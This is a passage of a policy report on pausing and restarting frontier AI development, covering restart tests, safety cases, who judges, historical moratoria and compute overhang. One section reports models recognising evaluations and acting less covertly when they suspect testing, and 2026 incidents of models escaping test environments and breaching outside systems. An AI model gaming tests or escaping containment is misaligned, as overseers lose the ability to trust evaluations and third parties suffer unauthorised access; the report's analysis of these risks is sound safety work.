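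Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming might be stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. If the two thresholds were the same, a developer could retrain the model on the tests it had failed until it barely passed, and small measurement errors could start and stop the work repeatedly.

They also describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

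| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
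| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least and consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, and a company that did could still break it and pay the penalty. A joint decision by competitors to stop or resume work might also violate antitrust law. They leave the hardest definitions to others, including how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar.

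Three years later, companies have carried out parts of the scheme but have not coordinated. OpenAI's pause of its largest training run over Astra's hacking ability resembles the second step, but no other developer is known to have stopped in response. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that Meta and OpenAI had also promised to stop development if they could not make their systems safe, and that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI but correct about the lack of any joint commitment.

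In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could serve as the mutual auditor. It had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies have since agreed to give outside evaluators much closer access, but these evaluators cannot order a pause or decide when one ends. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is closer to the legal version. According to Scripps News, it would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk.

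### What safety tests can miss

Every version of the scheme relies on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random piece of ordinary use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. These models are now old, and there is little reason to think their successors are worse at recognizing tests.

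A model that recognises a test may behave better because of it. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

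A little arithmetic shows how much this matters for a restart test. If a model misbehaves in a share p of tasks, the chance that n independent tests reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For testers to be 95% confident that p is below some small value, they need about

n = 3/p

tests without a single failure. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, they need about 30,000 clean tests. Now suppose that the model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide any information, so the number rises to

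n = 3 / (p × (1 − a))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the testers need 300,000 tests. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. Testers rarely know what share the model recognises, and a model that hides its recognition makes that share look smaller than it is. Bostrom's calculations about testing during a pause, which found modest benefits, do not account for models recognising tests.

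A test can also fail because a model does more than the testers intended. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts several cases from 2026. OpenAI models infiltrated Hugging Face and four other public services. Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office adds that more than 1,000 agents took part in the OpenAI breakout and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover it.

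In the Meta and Claude cases, the testers were wrong about what the model could reach, so the cases concern the quality of the test as much as the model. Alaga and Schuett had warned in 2023 that some evaluations resemble gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. A judge who requires more dangerous tests before a restart therefore also has to inspect the places where testers run them.

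Companies that have a lot to gain from passing may train models to do well on the known tests without making them safer. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Keeping some tests secret helps for a while, but it helps less if developers run the tests themselves, as they would in the voluntary version of coordinated pausing.

### Turning "safely and controllably" into a test

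Because no single test is reliable enough, a restart would probably depend on a safety case, a structured argument that a specific system is safe enough for a specific step. The developer has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim, and the judge looks for gaps. Engineers have long prepared such cases for nuclear plants and railways, but they can draw on decades of failures, and AI developers have far less experience.

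The table below applies this to the phrase "safely and controllably" from the superintelligence statement. Nobody has adopted these terms, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months, a model trained with up to three times the compute of the strongest existing one will not escape from its developer's monitored data centre, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Attacks on the containment by outside experts and by AI models, an inspection of the site, and complete records of every test, including failed ones |
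| Pass mark | No undetected escape in 3,000 varied attempts, and a shutdown within one minute of every alarm |
| Judge | Seven technical experts, of whom five must agree |
| Appeal | To a different panel within 30 days, over errors of fact or procedure |
| Expiry | After six months, or as soon as the developer changes the model, its tools or where it runs |

The claim is much narrower than "AI is safe". It leaves out public release, misuse by the developer's own staff and anything that happens after six months, each of which would need a separate claim. Because the claim must hold "even if it tries", it also matters less whether the model can tell it is being tested. The testers tell the model to attack rather than waiting to see whether it misbehaves, and they add human attackers who know how the containment works. The model could still hold back, so the human attackers need to be skilled.

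By the formula above, 3,000 attempts without an undetected escape would give 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, provided that the attempts resemble what the model would really do. The pass mark includes a shutdown because the risk grows with each additional attempt. If the operators stop the model at the first alarm, it gets only one attempt, and its chance of escape is at most 0.1%. If they keep restarting it and it makes 100 attempts, the maximum rises to almost 10%.

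The terms also have to cover unclear results, like those of Anthropic's biological tests. Here, any result short of the pass mark would count as a refusal. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as it should during a pause, because training is stopped by default.

The 30-day limit on deciding appeals applies to both sides. A company could appeal against a refusal, and another country or a group of scientists could appeal against an approval. The restart would stay on hold until the second panel decided. Without a deadline, anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could do so by appealing.

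Approval has to expire because the tests become outdated. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, the best AI attackers would be 2.3 times as capable as those the testers used after six months, and about 28 times as capable after two years. A pause would slow this growth but probably not stop it.

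### Experts, regulators, treaty bodies and parliaments

A judge can approve an unsafe restart or refuse a safe one, and the voting rule determines which mistake is more common. Suppose each judge makes either mistake 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Unsafe restart approved | Safe restart refused |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Two judges who must both agree | 4% | 36% |
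| Majority of three | 10% | 10% |

Judges who rely on the same tests will often make the same mistake, so extra judges help less than these figures suggest. They would help more if each judge had its own testers.

A panel of experts is best placed to find flaws in a safety case. But few people understand frontier training, and many of them work or used to work for the companies that want to restart, or have publicly called for a long ban. Their knowledge also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Experts agree much more easily on procedure than on danger. In the 2023 survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, for example, 98% of 51 experts thought laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities and 93% thought they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones, but the question did not define "sufficiently".

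National regulators can demand access that a panel cannot. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies would need a federal charter and have to open their systems, staff and facilities to inspectors. Another bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 2938, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. Regulators can also leave some of the testing to others. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, would define independent verification organisations and acceptable levels of protection against catastrophic risk.

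For now, the United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and in September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A national regulator also answers to a government that may want its own companies to win. China would not accept an American regulator's word that an American model was safe to train, nor would the United States accept a Chinese regulator's word about a Chinese model.

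An international body could judge restart tests for both countries. If both members of the initial council in Scher and colleagues' treaty had to approve a restart, there would be few unsafe restarts but many unnecessary refusals, as in the second row of the table. That bias is reasonable for the most dangerous steps, but requiring both approvals would be a poor way to decide on dozens of small ones. A country that was behind could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

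A legislature has the best claim to decide what risks the public should accept, but it cannot examine every model. Sanders's earlier moratorium bill, introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Congress can repeal its own laws at any time, so this condition mostly expresses an intention. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the superintelligence statement in support of the bill, but a vote in Congress is a very different test from scientific consensus. Congress could pass a weak law while most scientists were still worried, or pass no law even after they had stopped worrying.

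These judges are better at different parts of the decision. Legislatures, or governments negotiating a treaty, could set the limit on acceptable risk before anyone applies to restart, when nobody knows which company will benefit. Technical experts could then decide whether the evidence shows that the risk is within that limit, with national regulators providing access and an international body confirming the result. Fist and colleagues similarly want governments to specify thresholds for dangerous AI research in advance and to build the expertise to judge them. They also warn against creating a regulator that a few companies could misuse, which is a reason to publish the panel's reasoning and keep its members' terms short.

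### How much proof to ask for

Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and observe that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A risk two hundred times lower than 10% would be 0.05%. Nobody could establish such a figure for superintelligence by testing, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to count it. The figure would have to come from an argument about how the system works, but Scher and colleagues say nobody can currently fully explain why a model makes a particular choice.

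This leads some people to ask for something like a mathematical proof. Programmers can already prove that certain software meets its specification, but nobody has managed to write "does not disempower humanity" as a specification that a proof could use. Critics reply that the standard may never be met, which would make the pause a permanent ban. Carlsmith's objection that waiting has its own dangers applies here too.

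Supporters of a strict standard can answer that if developers cannot show that their methods are safe, they should find other methods. That position is coherent and may be right about superintelligence, but it is harder to combine with a resumable pause. Governments that joined expecting a restart would eventually realise that there was no way to qualify for one, and some would leave.

A judge need not be equally strict about every claim. The software that isolates a model from the internet is ordinary code whose purpose engineers can specify, so a judge could demand formal proofs for parts of it, along with thousands of failed attacks. The judge would have to accept weaker evidence about the model's intentions, and so allow only steps that depend little on them. OpenAI's breakout in July 2026 shows that containment deserves the stricter standard, since a small, supervised step is reversible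 only if the model stays where its developers put it. Publishing a model's weights is never reversible, and a system that could escape any containment would have to meet the strict standard for its intentions too, which developers may not be able to show for a long time.

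## How earlier moratoria ended

Scientists and governments have paused risky work in other fields, and most of those pauses have ended. The six described here covered gene splicing, two kinds of virus research, whaling, nuclear tests and deepwater oil drilling. None had a restart rule as detailed as those in the AI proposals, but they give some evidence of how reliably pauses end on their announced dates and how quickly work resumes afterwards.

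### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was planning experiments with genes from a tumour virus when a colleague warned him that the modified DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, so he postponed the experiments.

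On 26 July 1974, Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered only the experiments they considered most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. The moratorium was voluntary, and everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

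The letter set no end date, but the conference met seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the work should go ahead under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of these projects, issued the rules in July 1976.

The rules matched the precautions to the experiment. The lowest level of physical containment, P1, required only standard laboratory practice, while the highest, P4, required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. A second scale applied to the bacteria. At its middle level, scientists had to use a strain so weakened that only one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the top level, they also had to verify this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

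NIH could amend the rules as researchers gained experience, and within a few years that experience suggested the dangers were minimal. Of the six cases, this is the closest to a ramp-up, in which each relaxation depends on what people learned from the last one. But because the technique turned out to be fairly safe, nobody found out whether scientists would have accepted tighter rules if the early experiments had gone badly.

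### Two pauses in virus research

In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had already created such viruses, and a US advisory board feared that terrorists could use the details.

The pause lasted about a year, six times as long as announced. It ended on 23 January 2013 with a letter from 40 of the scientists who had joined it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the pause's aims had been met in some countries and were "close to being met in others". Those aims were to explain the research and give governments time to review their policies, neither of which required making the experiments safer.

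Work restarted country by country. The Netherlands and China appeared to be ready, and Canada allowed the experiments at the highest level of containment. Japan and the United States were still reviewing their rules, so scientists with US government funding, including Kawaoka, could not yet restart (WGBH, *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research*, 2013). Fouchier expected to resume the part of his work that had other funding within weeks. He said the group had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long it would take.

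The people who wanted to do the H5N1 experiments set the aims of the pause and then judged for themselves that those aims had been met. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had compared the risks with the benefits, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). An editorial in *Nature* also acknowledged that this analysis was still missing.

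Less than two years later, the US government stopped some of this research again. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories (described in Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on 'gain-of-function' studies*), it suspended funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The suspension had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

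The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. The government published guidance on how to review such projects in January 2017, but the health department needed another 11 months to turn it into a working procedure. The pause ended the day the procedure came out, 19 December 2017, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). It ended for the field as a whole, but since then NIH has had to refer any promising proposal that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen to a multidisciplinary panel before funding it.

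Research resumed after both pauses without any requirement to first settle how to share results safely. In 2013 the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm complained that a year of discussion had not resolved the question. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some experts still considered the responsible reporting of findings an open question when the second pause ended.

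### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, voted 25 to 7 in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes the clause, which also required the whaling commission to assess the effects "by 1990 at the latest" and to "consider modification" of the ban. The clause did not specify what would happen if members could not agree on a change. The limits stayed at zero, and raising them takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep the ban in place.

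According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, its scientific committee spent more than eight years developing a safe method of setting catch limits for plentiful whale stocks, and the commission accepted it. The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that members might lift the whaling ban the following April.

But members had agreed that an inspection scheme must come first. A working group began work on it in 1994 and had to settle how many international observers to send, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed a phased restart that would limit commercial whaling to national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments found the safeguards inadequate, and some objected to any link between finishing the inspection rules and lifting the ban. Japan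 put a full restart to a vote in 2005 and lost 23 to 29. A year later the working group reported an impasse and could not recommend any further joint work.

Better science and inspections could not settle the disagreement because some governments opposed whaling itself. The commission lists differing views on whether whaling was acceptable among the reasons for the original vote. An AI pause could attract a similar coalition, in which some members want to wait for better safety methods and others never want superintelligence built. If both groups had to consent to a restart, meeting the technical conditions would not be enough.

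The countries that most wanted to hunt whales did so despite the moratorium. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, and Japan, Norway and Iceland still hunt commercially, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Iceland sent out a ship in June 2026 after two years without a hunt, but its government also planned a bill to end whaling, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026).

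The whaling ban survived its latest challenge in October 2026, when a resolution to open a path back to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of a meeting in Hobart, as *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports. At the same meeting, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. This voting rule makes it hard to either add or remove protections.

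### Nuclear tests

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. After that, the United States would renew the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and the countries were making progress on wider arms control. Talks began on 31 October 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out last-minute tests in September and October, as Burr and Montford describe in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

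The Soviet Union then tested again in early November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension for the time being. *Time* reported that he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission the following year to extend it by two months.

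The negotiators never agreed on inspections, so neither condition for yearly renewal was met. Officials had to decide what to do when the extension ran out. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that Secretary of State Christian Herter favoured continuing privately "on a week-to-week basis", without committing to a date. Eisenhower let the moratorium expire on 31 December 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he promised only to announce any new tests in advance. None of the three countries tested for another 20 months, although the United States was no longer formally obliged to refrain.

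The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviet Union announced by radio on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume nuclear testing. The moratorium ended on 1 September, and more than 40 Soviet tests followed in about two months. A US official estimated at a November meeting, recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, that the Soviet Union had been preparing the logistics since the spring and designing weapons since 1958. The United States had also continued its weapons research, and had done so openly. But it needed two weeks to carry out an underground test, and it did not plan to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union started.

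In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He also thought it impossible to keep laboratories permanently ready to resume testing, because the best scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never take place. He softened the second view slightly in January 1963, when he postponed underground tests during new talks and said the United States was maintaining its readiness to resume at any time (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963).

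The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, or about 39 a year. After the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That total includes underground tests, and the Berlin crisis would probably have increased testing anyway, but work postponed during the moratorium probably explains part of the rise. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty left underground tests legal because the three countries still could not agree on inspections.

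### Deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. On 28 May, the US Department of the Interior ordered a halt of about six months to most deepwater drilling. A federal court lifted the moratorium on 22 June. Three weeks later, the department issued a new one, which was backed by more evidence and defined by the type of drilling equipment instead of the depth of the water.

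The second version of the deepwater drilling moratorium would end on 30 November, or earlier if the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, found that drilling could proceed safely. Under the terms described in the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), oil companies had to show that they could respond to a spill, while officials assessed the equipment for containing blowouts and gathered evidence on the causes of the accident. Existing wells could keep producing oil, and drilling in shallow water could continue.

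Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. The Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* cites new rules on well design and blowout preventers. It also notes that the ships and crews tied up by the spill were available again. Each company still had to prove it could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with the rules.

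For four months no company could meet the first requirement. An applicant first demonstrated that it could contain a blowout in mid-February 2011, according to *Status of Gulf of Mexico Well Permits*, published by the regulator, BOEMRE. The first permit followed on 28 February, for a well that Noble Energy had started drilling four days before the accident (BOEMRE, 2011). This was 139 days after the moratorium ended, slightly longer than the 137 days the moratorium itself had lasted, counted from the first order in May.

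Permits remained scarce for much of 2011. Offshore's *GoM operators still stymied by deepwater drilling permit delays* gives an average of 1.3 permits a month since February, compared with 5.8 historically. By March 2012, the total for the previous 12 months was only slightly below the level before the accident, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *US deepwater permits nearing issuance pace before Macondo oil spill* (2012). The two publications may have counted differently, since one well can need several permits.

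The delay was unpopular. Banerjee (2011) reported in the Los Angeles Times that courts and Congress were pressing the department to speed up approvals. A year after the moratorium ended, a House committee held a hearing on the damage to jobs. But companies could not yet show that they could contain a blowout, which was one of the main reasons for the moratorium. Salazar had in effect replaced a ban on everyone with a test for each company. An AI regulator could do the same, though a government that had promised companies a restart date would have to explain that this was only the date they could apply to restart.

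### Comparing the six

| Pause | Announced length | Actual length | Restart rule | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference | 7 months to the conference, 2 years to the NIH rules | Containment matched to the risk of each experiment | Scientists, then NIH | Work resumed, and the dangers proved small |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | 60 days | About a year | Resume in countries with suitable rules | The researchers | Some laboratories restarted while US-funded ones waited |
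| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Review of each risky project | US government | Funding became available case by case |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | No end date, review by 1990 | 40 years, still in force | Three-quarters vote to raise catch limits | Member governments | Three countries hunt commercially despite the ban |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | 2 years 10 months | Yearly renewal if inspections worked and arms control progressed | Soviet Union, alone | More than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962 |
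| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | About six months | 4.5 months, with a three-week gap | Proof of containment from each company | Interior Secretary | First permit after another 4.5 months |

Of the three pauses with an announced length, the H5N1 and nuclear pauses lasted longer than planned and the drilling pause ended early. The whaling ban stayed in force past its review date. Only the nuclear pause ended suddenly. The two virus pauses, the DNA moratorium and the drilling pause were replaced by conditions that let some work restart before the rest, but only the DNA rules included a procedure for adjusting those conditions as evidence came in.

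The moratoria that overran all depended on several parties finishing something first. Influenza researchers were waiting for several governments to write rules. Whaling countries had to agree on inspections among themselves, as did nuclear powers. Salazar, however, could end the drilling ban by himself, and his own department wrote the rules. This suggests that a pause lasts longer when more parties are involved, but the drilling ban also had the most obvious daily cost to business, and these cases are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

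These cases also cannot be used to estimate how often pauses overrun. Two of the three did, but that does not mean an AI pause has a 67% chance of overrunning, because these are famous cases chosen partly for their different endings. A pause that ended quietly on schedule would attract less attention. The two virus pauses also involved much the same research, so they are barely independent.

AI differs from all six cases in important ways. Commercial interests were small in 1974, although Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic DNA technique during the moratorium. NIH could also enforce its rules by withholding grants, whereas frontier AI companies mostly pay for their own training. Oil companies had more money at stake, but they could still drill the same oilfield after a delay, while an AI company that stops may permanently lose its lead.

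The nuclear moratorium is the best comparison for rivalry between states, and it held for almost three years without inspections. But in 1958 experts from both sides thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton. No similar network could detect a training run from abroad, so a government might learn of a violation much later than the US government did in 1961.

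AI methods also improve faster than whale stocks recover or governments write biosafety rules. If efficiency tripled every year, as in the earlier hypothetical, the overhang would let developers get about 20% more out of the same chips after a 60-day pause, and about 33 times as much after a pause as long as the one on gain-of-function funding.

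## Restarting slowly

When a halt ends, developers can use the chips and methods that accumulated during it to finish the remaining work faster than they could have before the halt. Regulators who wanted a gradual return could face faster progress than they interrupted.

### How overhang shortens the remaining work

Say that developers are 18 months from a dangerous level of capability when the halt begins. Their research capacity, meaning the amount of research they could do in a month, doubles every 12 months whether they use it or not. Without a halt, the research they did in those 18 months would be proportional to 2^1.5 − 1. After a halt of d months they have to do the same amount, but they begin with 2^(d/12) times the capacity. If they finish T months after the halt began, then:

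2^(T/12) = 2^(d/12) + 2^1.5 − 1

For a 12-month halt, the right-hand side is 3.83 and T is 23.2 months. Developers therefore need about 11 months after the restart instead of 18, so the halt delays them by only 5.2 months. For a 60-month halt, T is 61 months, which leaves about one month of work after the restart.

Gan also gets 5.2 months for a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario. He assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months, as it does here. He shows that the answer stays the same even if better models speed up research on their successors, because developers pass through the same series of models with or without a pause.

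The table gives the months of work left after the restart, for three rates of growth in research capacity.

| Length of halt | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.2 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 36 months | 3.6 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 60 months | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

A five-year halt would still postpone the dangerous level by 43 months in the fastest case. Overhang can offset at most 18 months of the delay, because the work would have taken only 18 months without a halt. But in that case developers would do those 18 months of work in one month, leaving researchers much less time to study each new model before the next one arrived. At full speed in Gan's scenario, developers cover the upper half of the capability range in three months. His equations imply that after a 60-month halt they would cover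 it in a week.

Recent data on chips support a doubling time for research capacity of between 12 and 18 months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fourfold a year, the rate Gan assumes. The world's stock of compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that it grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would double research capacity every 17 months under Gan's assumption about research speed. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the two companies kept growing fourfold a year for five years while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, their share of it would have to rise almost ninefold. The 18-month column is therefore the better guide to a long halt, if Gan is right about how much compute speeds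 up research.

Gan may be too cautious. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute would make an AI-driven burst of research about five times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under Gan's rule. With the higher figure and a compute stock that grows 2.6-fold a year, research capacity doubles in a little over 12 months. AI agents could shorten this further, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the same year.

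### Whether developers would catch up

All three columns assume that companies keep buying chips while they cannot train better models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* questions this and several other steps in the argument. It compares two simple models of a company that stops for two years. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the company jumps back to the curve when it resumes. In the other, the company resumes at its old rate and stays two years behind. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between but does not claim to know where. The formula above also gives a result in between, with a 12-month halt causing a 5.2-month delay.

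A good way to choose between the two models is to ask how well a training run the size of GPT-4's would have gone in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, progress depends on compute, and a company with enough chips can catch up at once. If it would have been much worse, developers need experience with models of intermediate size. AI Impacts thinks a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had completed a 10²⁷ run a year earlier, though it cannot say by how much. This makes the one-month figure for a five-year halt hard to believe. With over a hundred times as many chips, developers could in principle repeat an old training run in a day or two, but they would still need time to find out what had gone wrong.

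The reply about investment is that AI progress leads to more AI progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and help with research. A halt interrupts this, so developers would return to fewer chips than they would have had without it. If developers stopped buying chips completely and the stock stayed constant during the halt, the full 18 months of work would remain.

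A milder fall in investment makes less difference. If compute doubled only once a year, research capacity would double every 24 months on Gan's assumption, and a five-year halt would still leave only four months of work. The overhang after such a long halt would be small only if investment collapsed, which might not happen because companies could keep selling access to existing models and would need chips to run them. The dispute over investment matters most for long halts, because after a one-year halt 11 to 14 months of work remain in every column.

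A fast restart can also reduce some risks. Gan models a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario, assuming that safety research achieves nothing during it. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but developers then move through the later, more dangerous models faster, which removes 0.201. As a result, the chance of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points. In the same scenario, a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk because the model in use during the wait is already more dangerous.

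This result assumes that the hazard of each step doesn't depend on speed, and Gan notes that catching up could add risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to speed. The danger probably does rise this steeply at the speeds in the table, because testing a model and repairing its faults takes people weeks or months, and a company that could train a successor in days would be tempted to skip both.

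AI Impacts concludes that overhang causes trouble only if someone evades the restriction or the restriction ends suddenly. It advises governments, before capping training, to decide what will follow the cap, and suggests either safety tests for new training runs or a cap that rises gradually.

### A schedule for the ramp-up

Raising the compute cap by a fixed factor each period is the obvious way to restart gradually, but the factor has to be surprisingly small. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better methods also tripled the effect of a given amount of compute each year, as in the earlier hypothetical, the effective size of the largest run grew 15-fold a year. A cap that doubled every six months would permit 12-fold growth a year, which is more than nine-tenths of the old pace, measured in doublings.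 Even a cap that never rose would permit threefold growth a year, or about two-fifths of the old pace.

The schedule below is meant to double the effective size of the largest permitted run every six months, which is about half the old pace. It assumes a two-year halt during which research on methods continued and made training nine times as efficient. Sizes are relative to the largest run before the halt. No government has adopted such a schedule, and the numbers are illustrative.

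| Step | Months after restart | Efficiency of methods | Compute cap | Effective size of largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 times | 22% | 2 times |
| 2 | 6 | 16 times | 26% | 4 times |
| 3 | 12 | 27 times | 30% | 8 times |
| 4 | 18 | 47 times | 34% | 16 times |
| 5 | 24 | 81 times | 40% | 32 times |

The cap begins at less than a quarter of the old maximum because a run with the same compute as before would now have nine times the effective size. Without a cap, developers could also use the chips that had accumulated during the halt. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, they would have almost seven times as many, and the first run could be about 61 times the effective size of the last one before the halt. Under the schedule, runs do not reach that size for two and a half years.

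Regulators would have to measure the progress in methods before they set the first cap. They could ask developers to train small models with the old and new methods until both reached the same score, then compare how much compute each method used. Results from small models can be misleading, however, because some improvements only work at large scale, as AI Impacts points out. A cautious regulator would set the first cap below 22% and correct it after the first run.

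#### Checks between steps

Six months is long enough for a proper check at these sizes. By Fithian's estimate, a run 22% as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take about a month on the same chips. Developers could train in the first two months of each period, let outside experts test the model for the next three, and leave the last month for the judges to decide. Approval would cover only the next step. If the judges refused it, regulators would have to lower the cap by about 42% over the following six months to keep the permitted capability the same, because methods would keep improving.

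Like a slowdown, small steps reduce step hazard only if researchers learn something along the way. Suppose a single 32-fold jump has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five smaller steps divide the same hazard equally. If what researchers learn at each step halves the hazard of every later step, the total chance of catastrophe falls to about 8%. A ramp-up with quick, superficial checks would get little of this benefit.

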